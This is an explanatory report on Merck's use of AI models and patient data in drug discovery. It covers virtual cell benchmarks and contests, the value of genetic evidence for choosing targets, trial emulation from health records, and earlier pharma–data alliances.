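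The team tested KERMT on 30 properties using Merck's data on about 800,000 compounds. They trained it on older compounds and tested it on the newest fifth, much as Merck would use it in practice. KERMT was clearly the best of three models on 18 of the 30 properties. In a smaller public dataset, it was clearly the best on only 3 of 25 properties, while another model, KPGT, was best on 9. KERMT's advantage was generally greatest with large datasets, which a large drug company is more likely to have.

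Nvidia has since improved it. *Probabilistic Contrastive Pretraining for Multi-task ADME Property Prediction* (Xue, Veccham and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of 8% to 10% over the original on three sets of tests. Both versions deal only with molecules, so neither can predict what would happen inside a cell if a drug blocked its target perfectly.

### What the Billion Cell Atlas adds

The Illumina Billion Cell Atlas could give Merck the kind of data that TEDDY lacked. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, launched the atlas in January 2026 with Merck, AstraZeneca and Eli Lilly. Illumina's scientists use the gene-editing technology CRISPR to switch genes on or off in cells, then sequence the cells' RNA to see what else changed. The company plans to cover all 20,000 genes and more than 200 cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep growing in a laboratory (Illumina, 2026).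 It chose lines relevant to immune, neurological and other diseases.

By July, Illumina had sequenced more than 350 million of the planned billion cells (Illumina, 2026). That is already three times the size of TEDDY's training set, and the cells are more useful for learning about causes because scientists changed them deliberately. If genes A and B are both active in a cell line, the atlas should show whether switching off A affects B. Illumina says Merck plans to use the data to train its own foundation models and build virtual cells.

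If Illumina spread a billion cells evenly over 20,000 genes and 200 cell lines, each combination would get only 250 cells. That may be enough to detect a strong effect, but noise could hide a weak one. The dataset also leaves out almost all the effects of changing two genes at once, so Merck would still need a model to predict those.

Switching off a gene also only roughly imitates a drug. A drug may block a protein only partially, wear off after a few hours or act on other proteins. A cell line in a dish also lacks an immune system, gut bacteria and a ten-year history of inflammation, so a target could look excellent in the atlas and still make no difference to a patient.

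Merck's competitors can use the atlas too. AstraZeneca and Lilly have had access from the start, and Illumina added three more companies in July.

### What Mayo's data could add

Merck has said Mayo's data will help validate its AI models, but it hasn't published how it will connect the data to its cell models. The most plausible use is to check whether a pattern Merck finds in cells matches the course of a disease in people, though this is an inference.

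Suppose a virtual cell predicts that blocking a certain protein would quiet 30 inflammation genes in gut cells, and a laboratory experiment confirms it. Merck would still not know whether those 30 genes matter to patients. Mayo could measure them in stored gut tissue from 400 people with Crohn's disease and look up what happened to each person afterwards. The results might look like this:

| Activity of the 30 genes | Patients | Needed surgery within five years |
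|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Low | 200 | 30 (15%) |

Merck would then have more reason to pursue the target, but it would still need other evidence that the genes cause the damage. If both groups had needed surgery equally often, Merck might have dropped the idea before spending years on a drug.

Merck could also start with the patients. If Mayo found that people who don't respond to a common bowel disease drug have an unusual kind of immune cell, Merck could use a virtual cell to look for genes that would make those cells behave more like those in people who do. This would be a harder test because the model would have to work for patients' cells after learning mostly from cell lines.

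The two kinds of data don't fit together easily. TEDDY takes in RNA counts, so it can't use colonoscopy images, blood tests or doctors' notes. Merck would probably need Mayo to do single-cell sequencing on stored or new samples, and would also need models that can combine several kinds of data. Chevalier and colleagues plan to extend TEDDY beyond RNA. Raley reports that Merck and Harvard Medical School announced a project in April 2025 to build models that combine several kinds of data for immune diseases.

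Mayo could help most by providing more donors. The childhood Crohn's test had plenty of cells but only 16 donors, and extra sequencing would not have fixed that. A hospital group that sees thousands of people with bowel disease could provide samples from hundreds of them, along with records of how each person fared.

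## How well do virtual cell models predict what real cells do?

The best virtual cell models of late 2026 predict cells' responses better than simple guesses do, but they still get many of the affected genes wrong. Many other models do no better than assuming that every change to a cell has the same average effect. Nearly all the tests use cells in a dish, so a model could pass them all and still pick a drug target that makes no difference to patients.

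### What makes a test fair

Suppose scientists have switched off 1,000 genes, one at a time, in a cell line and measured how the other genes responded. To test a model, they could train it on the results for 800 of those genes, have it predict the results for the other 200, and compare its predictions with the measurements. If they trained it on all 1,000 results, it could do well by memorising them.

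Researchers can also withhold a cell line to test whether a model works for cells that nobody has experimented on, a donor to test whether it works for a new person's cells, or a compound to test whether it works for a new drug. The withheld cases need to differ from the training data. For example, one more breast cancer line is a weak test if the model has trained on several very similar ones.

A model's score is hard to interpret without a baseline, a prediction so simple that a good model should beat it. One baseline predicts that nothing changes. Another predicts that switching off any gene has the average effect of switching off the genes in the training data. The second baseline works surprisingly well because many such changes stress cells in similar ways, so a model can look accurate without having learned anything about a particular gene.

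When scientists change two genes at once, the usual baseline adds up their separate effects. Suppose a cell normally has 10 RNA copies of gene C, but 14 if scientists activate gene A and 13 if they activate gene B. The baseline's prediction for activating both is:

10 + (14 − 10) + (13 − 10) = 17

If the cells have 25 copies, A and B interact in a way that the sum doesn't capture. Finding such interactions is one of the main reasons to want a more complicated model.

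### Simple sums against deep learning

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep learning models with baselines like these. Five were foundation models, including scGPT and Geneformer, which Merck had also compared with TEDDY, according to *Arithmetic Outsmarts Seven Deep Neural Networks*.

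In one test, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used experiments in which scientists had activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line. All seven models had substantially larger errors than simply adding the effects of the two single genes in each pair. Addition does well because interactions are uncommon, with 5,035 found out of a possible 124,000, or about 4%.

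The deep learning models also did poorly at finding that 4%. In slides for an industry workshop, EMBL (2025), the European laboratory where part of the team worked, reported that every method was worse at finding interactions than the guess that nothing changes.

The models also did no better than the average response at predicting the effects of changing single genes they hadn't seen. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep learning-based predictions of gene perturbation effects*, suggests a reason. The foundation models had learned from untouched cells, as TEDDY did. A simple linear model that the team trained on other experiments, in which scientists had deliberately changed genes, reliably beat all the others.

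### VCBench and the 50 most affected genes

*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, three of them baselines, on data from seven studies. One study covered immune cells from eight donors before and after treatment with interferon beta, a natural antiviral signal that doctors also use to treat multiple sclerosis.

The team withheld some donors' data and had the models predict how those donors' cells would respond. For all nine models, the correlation between the predicted and measured changes was above 0.9, where 1 is perfect. But the models' lists of the 50 most affected genes included only about 17 or 18 of the 50 genes on the measured list, an overlap of about 0.35.

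An invented example with eight genes shows how both results can be true:

| Gene | Measured change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| A | +20 | +20 |
| B | +2 | 0 |
| C | +2 | 0 |
| D | +2 | 0 |
| E | 0 | +2 |
| F | 0 | +2 |
| G | 0 | +2 |
| H | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the predicted and actual effects is 0.96, almost entirely because the model predicts gene A correctly. But the four most affected genes are A, B, C and D, and the model's top four are A, E, F and G, so the overlap is only 25%. If A responds to almost any treatment and C causes the disease, the model is wrong about the most important gene.

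Something similar probably happened with the donors. Interferon beta strongly activates a well-known group of genes in nearly everyone, so a model can get a high correlation by predicting that a new donor will respond like the others. A drug company would often care more about how that donor differs.

The team also tested the models on cancer cell lines treated with three drugs. When it withheld lines unlike the training lines, rather than random ones, the overlap fell by 21% but the correlation fell by only 3%. A company that looked only at the correlation would hardly notice that the models were worse at finding the affected genes in these lines.

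Gene pairs were harder to predict. Even when both genes had appeared in the training data, the overlap was below 0.20 for every model, or fewer than 10 genes out of 50. Among the genes that changed most, the models got the direction of the change wrong 23% of the time, rising to 36% when neither gene in the pair had appeared in training.

For new compounds, two models correctly predicted about 81% of the time whether a gene would become more or less active. But the changes they predicted were on average less than 30% of the real size. One baseline got the overall size about right but the direction right only 49% of the time, no better than chance. If a model underestimated every compound's effect by the same proportion, a company could still use it to rank compounds by strength, but not to judge whether any of them was strong enough to work.

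No model came first on every kind of task, and two of the baselines had the best average ranks for new donors and for new compounds. The nine models didn't include the large models that did best in late 2026, so VCBench is better evidence of what a high score can hide than of how good the latest models are.

### Do the tests hide real progress?

Some researchers argue that baselines have outperformed virtual cell models partly because of the scoring method. Many comparisons use mean squared error, which squares the error for each gene and takes the average. Most genes don't respond to a given change, so this measure favours a model that predicts very little response.

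Suppose 30 of 10,000 genes change, each by 2 units. A model predicts 20 of them perfectly and misses the other 10, but it is also off by 0.2 on each of the 9,970 genes that didn't change. The squared errors add up to:

- **Model:** 10 × 2² + 9,970 × 0.2² = about 439
- **Guess of no change:** 30 × 2² = 120

The guess wins easily even though it finds none of the affected genes. A biologist would much rather have the model.

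*PerturBench* (2024) raises this objection to several earlier comparisons, including the one by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues. According to Mao and colleagues, Miller and colleagues argued in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2026 that deep learning models can beat baselines on calibrated measures. Roughly, a calibrated measure gives a low score to an uninformative guess and a high score to a repeat of the real experiment. A measure that gives both similar scores can't show whether a model is good.

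The objection is sound, but it doesn't fully explain the poor results of the 2025 models. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also counted how many real interactions each method found, a measure that doesn't favor cautious predictions in the same way, and the deep learning models still did worse. Mao and colleagues used several measures and found no consistent advantage for complicated models.

Choosing a different measure doesn't always solve the problem, because a model can improve on one measure while getting worse on another. Mao and colleagues trained one model, PRNet, in two ways on the same data. The second raised its accuracy in predicting the direction of change from 79% to 88%, but the overlap between its predictions and the 50 most affected genes fell from 14% to 4%. A developer could truthfully advertise the first result and leave out the second.

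### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, runs a yearly public contest for these models. In 2025, teams predicted how human embryonic stem cells respond when scientists turn down particular genes. More than 300 teams submitted final entries. Almost all had a higher average error than the baseline, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*.

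Average error had little effect on the rankings, because Arc didn't penalise teams for being worse than the baseline. Another score measured whether a team's predictions for different genes were distinct enough to match to the right experiments. Teams found they could raise this score by exaggerating the changes they predicted. Some simple transformations of the numbers multiplied a team's score, and in some cases random data treated this way beat the top models, according to *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (2025).

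Complicated models had no great advantage either. The team that won the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge, from BioMap Research, combined deep learning with ordinary statistics because AI alone didn't consistently beat statistical baselines. A team of three came 14th with a model that took only minutes to train, according to *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*. Turbine, whose simulated cancer cells Merck signed up to use, did well with a regression model, as the company describes in *How did we get a regression model to the top*.

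Arc made the 2026 contest harder. Teams had to predict the effects of turning down genes in cell lines for which they had seen only untouched cells, and Arc ranked them on six measures. These were the top three, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026):

| Team | Score | Main source of data |
|---|---|---|
| Illumina | 0.4399 | Its own Billion Cell Atlas |
| FlowState, two independent researchers | 0.3348 | 222 public datasets |
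| Xaira Therapeutics | 0.3263 | Its own and outside experiments, covering over 37 million cells |

The leading teams looked up what had happened when scientists turned down the same gene in other cells, then adjusted the result for the new cell line, rather than relying on a foundation model to work out the answers from untouched cells. They could do this because outside experiments in two widely used cell lines already covered 298 of the 300 genes. The method is sensible, but it would help less with a gene that nobody had tested.

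The results support the idea that large perturbation datasets help. Illumina finished 0.105 ahead of second place, while only 0.02 separated second from seventh. Illumina (2026) credited the Atlas for the win, and Merck also has access to the Atlas. But Illumina had its own statistical methods as well, so the contest can't show how much of the lead came from the data. FlowState beat Xaira, which had much larger resources, by carefully cleaning public data.

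More data can also make predictions worse. In VCBench, Mao and colleagues added extra K562 experiments to the training data and tested the models on K562 cells from another study. One added dataset improved all six measures on average, but a different dataset from the same original study worsened all six. Merck would therefore have to check each combination of Atlas data, public data and its own experiments rather than pool everything.

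Arc's analysis of the 2026 entries found two weaknesses that matter for drug discovery. The first is that the models predicted overly similar responses across different kinds of cell. On a scale where 1 means identical, real responses to the same change in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.55, but the top ten models predicted 0.77 to 0.89. A company usually wants a drug to affect diseased cells and leave healthy ones alone. Researchers using a model with this weakness could miss a target that would make this possible, or fail to notice that acting on a target would also disturb the heart.

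The models also predicted far too many changes. Turning down a gene typically had a clear effect on 22 to 44 others, but Illumina's winning model predicted effects on about 500 in the practice round. Even if those 500 had included every affected gene, more than nine in ten would have been wrong. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models didn't yet add much to what scientists could learn from a real measurement in another cell line, DeepTech深科技 reported.

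### CellGemma beats the average

On 1 December 2026, Google DeepMind released CellGemma, a language model it had adapted to predict how cells respond to drugs, genetic changes and immune signals. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) tested it in 32 settings with withheld cells, donors, genes or drugs. It recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for a baseline that predicted the average response. The best published model that could handle a similarly broad range of tests recovered 31%, slightly less than the baseline.

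Repeating an experiment gives somewhat different results, so no model can match the measurements perfectly. CellGemma captured about half of what was achievable given this noise.

Part of the improvement probably comes from training CellGemma to predict how a drug's effect differs from the average drug's effect. If drugs raise a gene's activity by 5 units on average and a particular drug raises it by 8, CellGemma has to predict the extra 3. It isn't rewarded for learning the average, which seems to have taken up much of earlier models' training. It also trained on more data, with 564 million cell profiles and 15,905 different perturbations. The 49% is a correlation score, however, so it doesn't show how many of the 50 most affected genes CellGemma would find.

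Doctors can engineer a patient's immune cells to attack cancer cells that carry a certain protein, but some thyroid tumours have little or none of the target protein, GPNMB. Wang and colleagues also used CellGemma to search 15,000 compounds for ones that would make the cancer cells produce more of it, then tested promising ones in the laboratory. Some raised GPNMB and helped immune cells kill the cancer. However, *CellGemma* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI developers, reports almost no added effect in one of the three cell lines.

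Like CellGemma, the recent model MRFlow beat simple baselines. Yang and Su (2026) reported that it had the best combined score on all eight gene and drug datasets they tried, ahead of scGPT and three simple baselines. Half of that score depends on the 20 most affected genes, so a model can't do well just by being right about genes that hardly change. But Yang and Su trained MRFlow separately for each dataset, which makes the task easier than the one Arc set in 2026.

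Google has made CellGemma free to download under a licence that allows commercial use, so Merck or any competitor could start with it instead of building everything itself. Its training data came mostly from cancer and immune cells. The model may therefore suit some work on inflammatory diseases, but nobody has shown that it works equally well for the cells that line the gut or form the skin.

### What the results mean for a drug company

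A model can be wrong most of the time and still save a company money. Suppose 1% of 15,000 compounds have a useful effect and a laboratory can test only 50. If it picked them at random, it would find an average of 0.5 useful compounds. If a model picked them and 10% were useful, the laboratory would find about five, even though the other 45 predictions were wrong. Models like CellGemma may already be good enough for this kind of search, because experiments quickly reveal their mistakes.

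Choosing a target is riskier, because the company may not discover a mistake until it has spent years on a drug. Even if a model correctly predicts that blocking a protein calms immune cells in a dish, other cells in a patient might produce the same inflammatory signal, or the protein might matter only early in the disease, before most people see a doctor. Merck would need evidence from patients, including human genetics and clinical trials.

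Researchers often can't test the most relevant cells. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that some diseased cells don't behave normally outside the body and others won't multiply in a laboratory. Arc therefore wants models that can apply results from tested cells to untested ones, but nobody can directly check the predictions for cells that can't be tested. Stored tissue from Mayo could show what these cells look like untreated, but usually not how they would have responded to a drug.

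A company would also want to know why a model predicts that a target will work. *PertReason* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on predicting whether a gene's activity would rise, fall or stay the same, and on explaining the chain of events in the cell. Some gave the right answer with a faulty explanation, such as a chain of events that would have moved the gene's activity in the opposite direction. A model like that could fail on a patient's cells even if it predicts familiar cells correctly.

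Turbine recommends testing virtual cells on the task a company will use them for, because RNA is only an indirect sign of a cell's condition. For example, Merck could have a model rank targets from its old programmes and check whether those that led to medicines ranked above those that failed. Merck would have to keep the outcomes out of the model's training data, and it might have too few successes to learn much from the test.

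Merck may have done this already. No public test covers its private models, and Merck wasn't among the top seven teams in the 2026 Challenge, so outsiders can't tell whether its models are better than CellGemma or worse than the average response.

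## Can patient data and AI improve the choice of drug programmes?

Patient data can probably help a company choose better drug targets, and the strongest evidence comes from genetics. Among programmes from 2000 onwards, those whose target had support from human genetics were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to the market as those without it. The evidence for AI is weaker. Drugs found with AI have done well in Phase 1, which mainly tests the molecule, but no better than other drugs in Phase 2, where a badly chosen target usually becomes apparent.

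### Where drug programmes fail

A drug entering Phase 1 has about a 6.7% chance of reaching the market, according to Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which uses data from 2014 to 2023. At those rates, this is what would happen to 1,000 drugs:

| Stage | Share that succeed | Drugs left |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47% | 470 |
| Phase 2 | 28% | 132 |
| Phase 3 | 55% | 72 |
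| Regulator's review | 92% | 67 |

Phase 1 removes the most drugs, but Phase 2 has the lowest success rate, and by then the company has spent much more on each drug. If Merck started from these averages and doubled its Phase 2 success rate to 56%, with nothing else changing, 133 of the 1,000 drugs would reach the market instead of 67.

Success rates for drug programmes have been falling. People in the industry often quote a figure of 10%, which Chancellor (2024) traces to a 2014 article that put it at 10.4%. According to Norstella, the steepest drop has been in Phase 1, where the rate fell from more than 75% in 2006–2008 to less than 40% more recently. The industry's overall rates held steady in 2025, Roland (2026) reported for the health data company IQVIA in *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*.

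Norstella's explanation is partly that companies are trying newer targets in harder diseases. They also drop drugs that might work but would sell poorly against a competitor's, and better patient data wouldn't prevent that. More encouragingly, companies increasingly measure biomarkers in Phase 1, which lowers the Phase 1 success rate but lets them stop a drug that isn't having the expected effect before they pay for a larger trial. If Mayo's data helped Merck abandon bad programmes sooner, Merck's Phase 1 success rate might fall too, so its Phase 2 and 3 rates would be a better guide to whether its choices had improved.

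A drug that acts on the right target can still fail in Phase 2 because the molecule doesn't reach the right tissue, the dose is too low or the company enrolled the wrong patients. Mayo's data could help Merck choose targets and patients, but they would do little to improve a molecule.

### What a filter is worth

At best, patient data will help Merck rule out more wrong targets than right ones, but Merck still won't know for certain which targets are right. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

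Suppose 10 of 100 candidate targets are right, meaning that a good drug acting on them would help patients. A filter keeps 70% of the right targets. Its value then depends on how many of the 90 wrong ones it also keeps:

| | No filter | Filter that keeps 20% of wrong targets | Filter that keeps 50% of wrong targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right targets left | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Wrong targets left | 90 | 18 | 45 |
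| Total left | 100 | 25 | 52 |
| Share that are right | 10% | 28% | 13% |

A company using the stricter filter would have to pursue between three and four targets for each right one, compared with ten with no filter. With the looser filter, it would have to pursue more than seven, a fairly small improvement.

Both filters keep 70% of the targets of successful drugs, so they would score the same on a test that used only those targets. A fair test of Merck's models therefore has to include many targets that failed.

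The company loses three right targets either way. It will probably never learn that they were right, because it won't make drugs against targets it has rejected, though a competitor might.

If the company added a second filter that was as good as the stricter one and made unrelated mistakes, about five of the eight or nine remaining targets would be right, or 58%. But the company would have thrown out half of the right targets over the two rounds. Two analyses of the same hospital's records would probably share some mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

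### Gene variants as natural experiments

Genetics can be a good filter for drug programmes because each parent passes on one of their two copies of a gene more or less at random, long before most diseases begin. If a variant weakens a protein, its carriers are a bit like trial participants randomly assigned to take a drug against that protein for life. Comparing them with non-carriers can help estimate the drug's effects, an approach called Mendelian randomization.

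Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 people carry such a variant, and 2% of the carriers get a disease, compared with 4% of everyone else. That would suggest that the protein helps cause the disease and that blocking the protein might help. Neither the disease nor its treatment can have caused the inherited variant, so researchers avoid two problems they face with blood tests and tissue samples.

The best-known success in using genetics to choose a drug target is PCSK9, a protein that raises cholesterol. People born with a weakened version have low cholesterol and fewer heart attacks, and several companies have made drugs that block the protein, including Merck's new cholesterol pill. But *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* describes PCSK9 as an outlier, so it is a poor guide to how much genetics usually helps.

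Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, tried to measure this across the industry. They took 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease from a commercial database of drug programmes. They compared these with 81,939 known links between a gene and a disease or other trait. A pairing had genetic support if one of these links connected the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar one. 2,166 pairings (7.3%) had such support.

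The team then calculated relative success, which is a simple ratio:

relative success = success rate with genetic support ÷ success rate without it

Programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to the market as those without it. About 5% of the programmes in human trials had genetic support. If Norstella's overall success rate of 6.7% applied to the same programmes, about 16% of those with genetic support would succeed, compared with about 6% of the others. Most programmes with genetic support would therefore still fail.

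In most areas of medicine, the advantage was greatest in Phases 2 and 3, when companies test whether a drug works, as expected if genetics helps identify the right targets. Relative success was highest, at 3.7, for genes in which a mutation is known to cause a disease by itself, probably in part because researchers can be more confident that they have the right gene.

Common diseases usually involve many genetic variants that each change the risk only slightly. Minikel and colleagues found no significant sign that such variants point to weak drug targets. A variant may alter a protein only a little, while a drug can block most of it. Whether researchers had identified the right gene mattered more, since a variant often lies near several genes.

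Merck probably wouldn't get the full 2.6-fold benefit by choosing targets with genetic support. Minikel and colleagues studied past programmes, and for most of these the genetic evidence appeared only after the company had chosen the target. They therefore showed that genetic support is associated with success, but not that companies do better when they use genetics to choose. In *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, King, Davis and Degner (2019) came closer to testing this by checking whether genetic evidence predicted later successes. It did for diseases caused by a single gene.

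The 2.6 also comes only from targets that companies already considered good enough for human trials. A company that took targets straight from a list of genes linked to a disease would do much worse. Minikel and colleagues give figures for type 2 diabetes:

| Genes linked to type 2 diabetes | Number of genes | Targets of drugs on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Genes that cause single-gene forms of diabetes | 19 | 4 (21%) |
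| Other genes that researchers had linked to it before 2020 | 217 | 1 (0.5%) |
| Genes that researchers linked to it from 2020 onwards | 645 | 2 (0.3%) |

Genetic support may also be less useful for drugs that reduce inflammation in many diseases. Minikel and colleagues found that targets with many approved uses were less likely to have genetic support for each use. They give the example of NR3C1, the receptor on which cortisone acts. Cortisone is Merck and Mayo's most famous joint success, and a company that relied only on genetics might have passed over its target.

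Merck doesn't need Mayo for most of these links, because researchers have published large collections of them. Minikel and colleagues used results from UK Biobank and the Finnish project FinnGen, among others. Mayo could add more by showing how a disease progressed in people with different variants. Published studies mostly compare people who have a disease with people who don't, but a variant that helps start multiple sclerosis may have little to do with how fast it gets worse. People taking Merck's drug would already have the disease, so a target that affects its progress would be more useful to them.

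Such a study could still go wrong if a variant is more common in people of a particular ancestry who also differ in diet or medical care, so researchers would have to adjust for that. They would also need many patients. If one person in 1,000 carries a variant that disables a gene, a group of 10,000 people with multiple sclerosis would include only about ten carriers, which is too few to learn much about how their disease progressed.

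### Dividing a disease into types

BioPharm International reported that Merck and Mayo want to find groups of patients whose disease has the same biological basis. If they succeed, Merck could run smaller trials and rescue some drugs that would otherwise seem to fail.

Suppose a drug works only against one type of a disease, and 30% of patients have that type. Among them, 50% improve on the drug and 20% on placebo. Among everyone else, 20% improve on either. In a trial open to all patients, 29% would improve on the drug and 20% on placebo. The company would need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If it enrolled only people with that type, it would need about 40 in each group, although it would have to test around 270 patients to find those 80.

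Treatment can make patients with the same type of disease look as if they have different types. Steroids change the activity of many genes, so software that sorts tissue samples by gene activity might separate patients who were taking steroids from those who weren't. Doctors also tend to give steroids to sicker patients, so the two groups could have different outcomes as well. A researcher could then conclude that they had different types of disease, when the main difference was steroid use. Samples taken before treatment would avoid this problem, but many patients come to Mayo after other doctors have tried several drugs.

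Chance can mislead researchers too. If they compare patients in 20 unrelated ways and use the common 5% threshold for statistical significance, they should expect about one apparent difference even if none is real. They can guard against this by checking whether the types they find in one hospital's patients also appear in another's. Mayo's network should make this easier, as long as the other hospital has made the same molecular measurements.

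### Checking a prediction against patients' outcomes

If a model predicts that a protein drives a disease, Merck can check whether Mayo patients with more of the protein fared worse. The main danger is confounding, in which something else affects both the protein and the outcome. Smoking, for instance, changes the levels of many proteins and makes Crohn's disease worse. A protein that smoking raises could seem to cause the damage even if it did nothing. Researchers can adjust for smoking and other confounders only if doctors recorded them.

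Referral of unusual patients to Mayo can also distort the results. Imagine 1,000 people with a disease in which the level of a certain protein has nothing to do with severity. Their doctors send Mayo everyone with severe disease and everyone with a high level of the protein, but only a fifth of those with neither:

| | Severe, all patients | Mild, all patients | Severe, at Mayo | Mild, at Mayo | Share severe at Mayo |
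|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High protein level | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Low protein level | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50 | 83% |

Someone with only Mayo's records would think the protein protects people. Merck might then reject a good drug that blocked it, or try to raise levels of the protein for no reason. Real referrals are more complicated than this example, and the bias could go in either direction. Mercy's hospitals presumably treat more ordinary cases, so Merck could check whether a pattern from Mayo also appears there.

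Missing records can also make a treatment seem better or worse than it is. It will seem worse if patients who recover stop coming to Mayo, and better if patients who need surgery have it at a hospital near home. Even a patient's complete test results can be a poor basis for comparison, because doctors order more tests when they are worried.

Patient outcomes are nevertheless a valuable check on Merck's models, especially because virtual cell models still misidentify many of the affected genes. If a prediction from cells also fits the course of the disease in patients at Mayo and at Mercy, as well as the results of genetic studies, the same mistake is less likely to explain all three matches. A prediction deserves much less trust if it fits only Mayo's records.

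### Running a trial on old records

Maneesh Goyal of Mayo Clinic Platform told MedCity News that drug companies use Orchestrate to run what he called a "synthetic trial". He said a company can use it simply to count how many patients would qualify for a planned trial. If almost none would, the company can change the eligibility rules before enrolment starts at any hospital. More ambitiously, it can try to estimate the trial's result.

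Researchers call the second approach target trial emulation. They first describe the trial they would like to run, including who could join, which treatments to compare and what outcome to measure. They then search the records for patients who would have qualified and who started one of the treatments. Since doctors chose those treatments for a reason, the researchers match or weight the patients to make the groups similar. Finally, they follow everyone from the start of treatment and compare the outcomes.

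A simulated trial can test a drug only if some patients have already taken it. Mayo has no such data for drugs that Merck hasn't yet invented, so it can't use a simulated trial to show whether a new target is right. Simulation could still help Merck choose which patients to enrol or which treatment to use as a comparison. For example, records could show how quickly patients on standard care usually get worse. This matters because tulisokibart's failed lung trial may have enrolled people whose disease was too stable to show a benefit.

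The RCT-DUPLICATE project tested this method by trying to reproduce the results of 32 real trials using three American databases of insurance claims. Its researchers chose trials that mattered to regulators and whose treatments, patients and main outcomes they could identify in claims, according to *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*. The correlation between the trial results and the claims results was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. That is good, but other trials might be harder to reproduce.

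Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, combined 49 studies, including RCT-DUPLICATE, that had tried to reproduce a total of 106 trial results:

| | All 106 comparisons | 62 that copied the trial closely |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the real trials | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 79% | 87% |

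The bottom row is less impressive than it looks, because a small study can count as agreeing with a trial merely by having a wide margin of error.

Wang and colleagues also compared the size of the effects. If a drug multiplies the risk of a heart attack by 0.80 in a trial and by 0.76 in the simulated version, the simulated figure is 5% lower. Across all the comparisons, the simulated figures were on average only 3% lower, which could be chance. But errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The simulated figures were 24% lower than the real ones for blood clots and 20% higher for lung outcomes. The small average difference is therefore not much help to a company that wants to know the likely error in a single simulated trial.

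The method did worse when patients in the records differed from those in the trial, when researchers could measure the outcome only roughly, or when the treatment took a long time to work. An earlier analysis of RCT-DUPLICATE also found problems with slow-acting treatments, treatments that began in hospital, and trials in which patients had to stop their usual medicine.

These weaknesses are a concern for Merck's three diseases. Drugs for multiple sclerosis can take years to show whether they slow disability. Heart attacks and deaths are fairly easy to find in records, but a doctor may not record how badly a patient's eczema itches. Evidence on these diseases is also thin. Of the 106 comparisons, 43 were in cardiology, 11 in neurology, and only two each in gastroenterology and dermatology. Only 11 of the 106 mainly used electronic medical records or similar routine data, which Mayo has in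 abundance.

Another reason for caution is that a researcher copying a finished trial usually knows its result and could, even unintentionally, keep adjusting the analysis until it matches. Only 17 of the 49 studies had a publicly registered plan. Merck could test the method more convincingly by simulating one of its own trials and recording the prediction before the real result came in.

### What came of two earlier data alliances

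The closest precedent with a long record is the partnership between Regeneron and Geisinger. In 2014, Regeneron, an American drug company, agreed to sequence the genes of volunteers at Geisinger, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, and link the results to their health records. In 2018, the partners reported that people with a variant that disables the gene HSD17B13 were less likely to develop chronic liver disease. Regeneron and the biotechnology company Alnylam then developed a drug that silences the gene and took it into Phase 2 trials. Merck hopes for this kind of result, though a drug in Phase 2 may still fail.

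The alliance also strengthened the case for a target that Regeneron had already chosen. The partners found that people with a disabled copy of the gene ANGPTL3 had 41% lower odds of coronary artery disease. In 2021, the FDA approved Regeneron's antibody against the protein, evinacumab, for a rare inherited form of very high cholesterol. Regeneron had begun testing the antibody in people before it published the ANGPTL3 finding, so the alliance deserves only part of the credit. No approved drug yet seems to have a target that Regeneron first found in Geisinger's data.

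GSK's exclusive alliance with 23andMe, which began in 2018, produced less. The two companies started about 50 programmes over its five years. Few reached human trials, and none seems to have produced an approved medicine. One that reached trials tested an antibody against CD96, a protein on immune cells, as a cancer treatment. GSK later paid $20 million for another year of access to the data, this time without exclusivity. 23andMe stopped developing drugs in 2024 and filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Its collapse is little evidence about the value of its data, because it had other serious problems, including falling sales of its DNA kits.

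Mayo's data are more like Geisinger's than 23andMe's. 23andMe relied largely on customers' answers to questionnaires, while a hospital has laboratory results, scans and records of years of treatment. Merck therefore has reason to expect more than GSK got, but it should also expect to wait. Minikel and colleagues cite earlier work in which programmes that began with a genetic finding took an average of 13 years to reach a first trial and 21 years to reach approval. By that standard, both alliances are too young for a final judgement.

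### What AI has improved so far

By July 2025, 117 drugs that companies had found or developed with AI had entered human trials, according to a conference abstract described in IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). The July 2025 cut-off date is from the website *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*. Of these drugs, 60 had completed Phase 1 and 8 had completed Phase 2. Other trackers count more than 173, mostly because there is no agreed definition of such a drug. As of October 2026, the FDA hadn't approved any of them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

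Success rates for molecules found with AI look better in Phase 1 than in Phase 2. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 24 of these molecules had completed Phase 1 by the end of 2023 and 21 had succeeded, or 88%, compared with a usual range of 40% to 65%. In Phase 2, about 40% succeeded, compared with Norstella's figure of 28% for all drugs. However, the Phase 2 sample was small, and researchers who compared the rate with older industry averages found no advantage.

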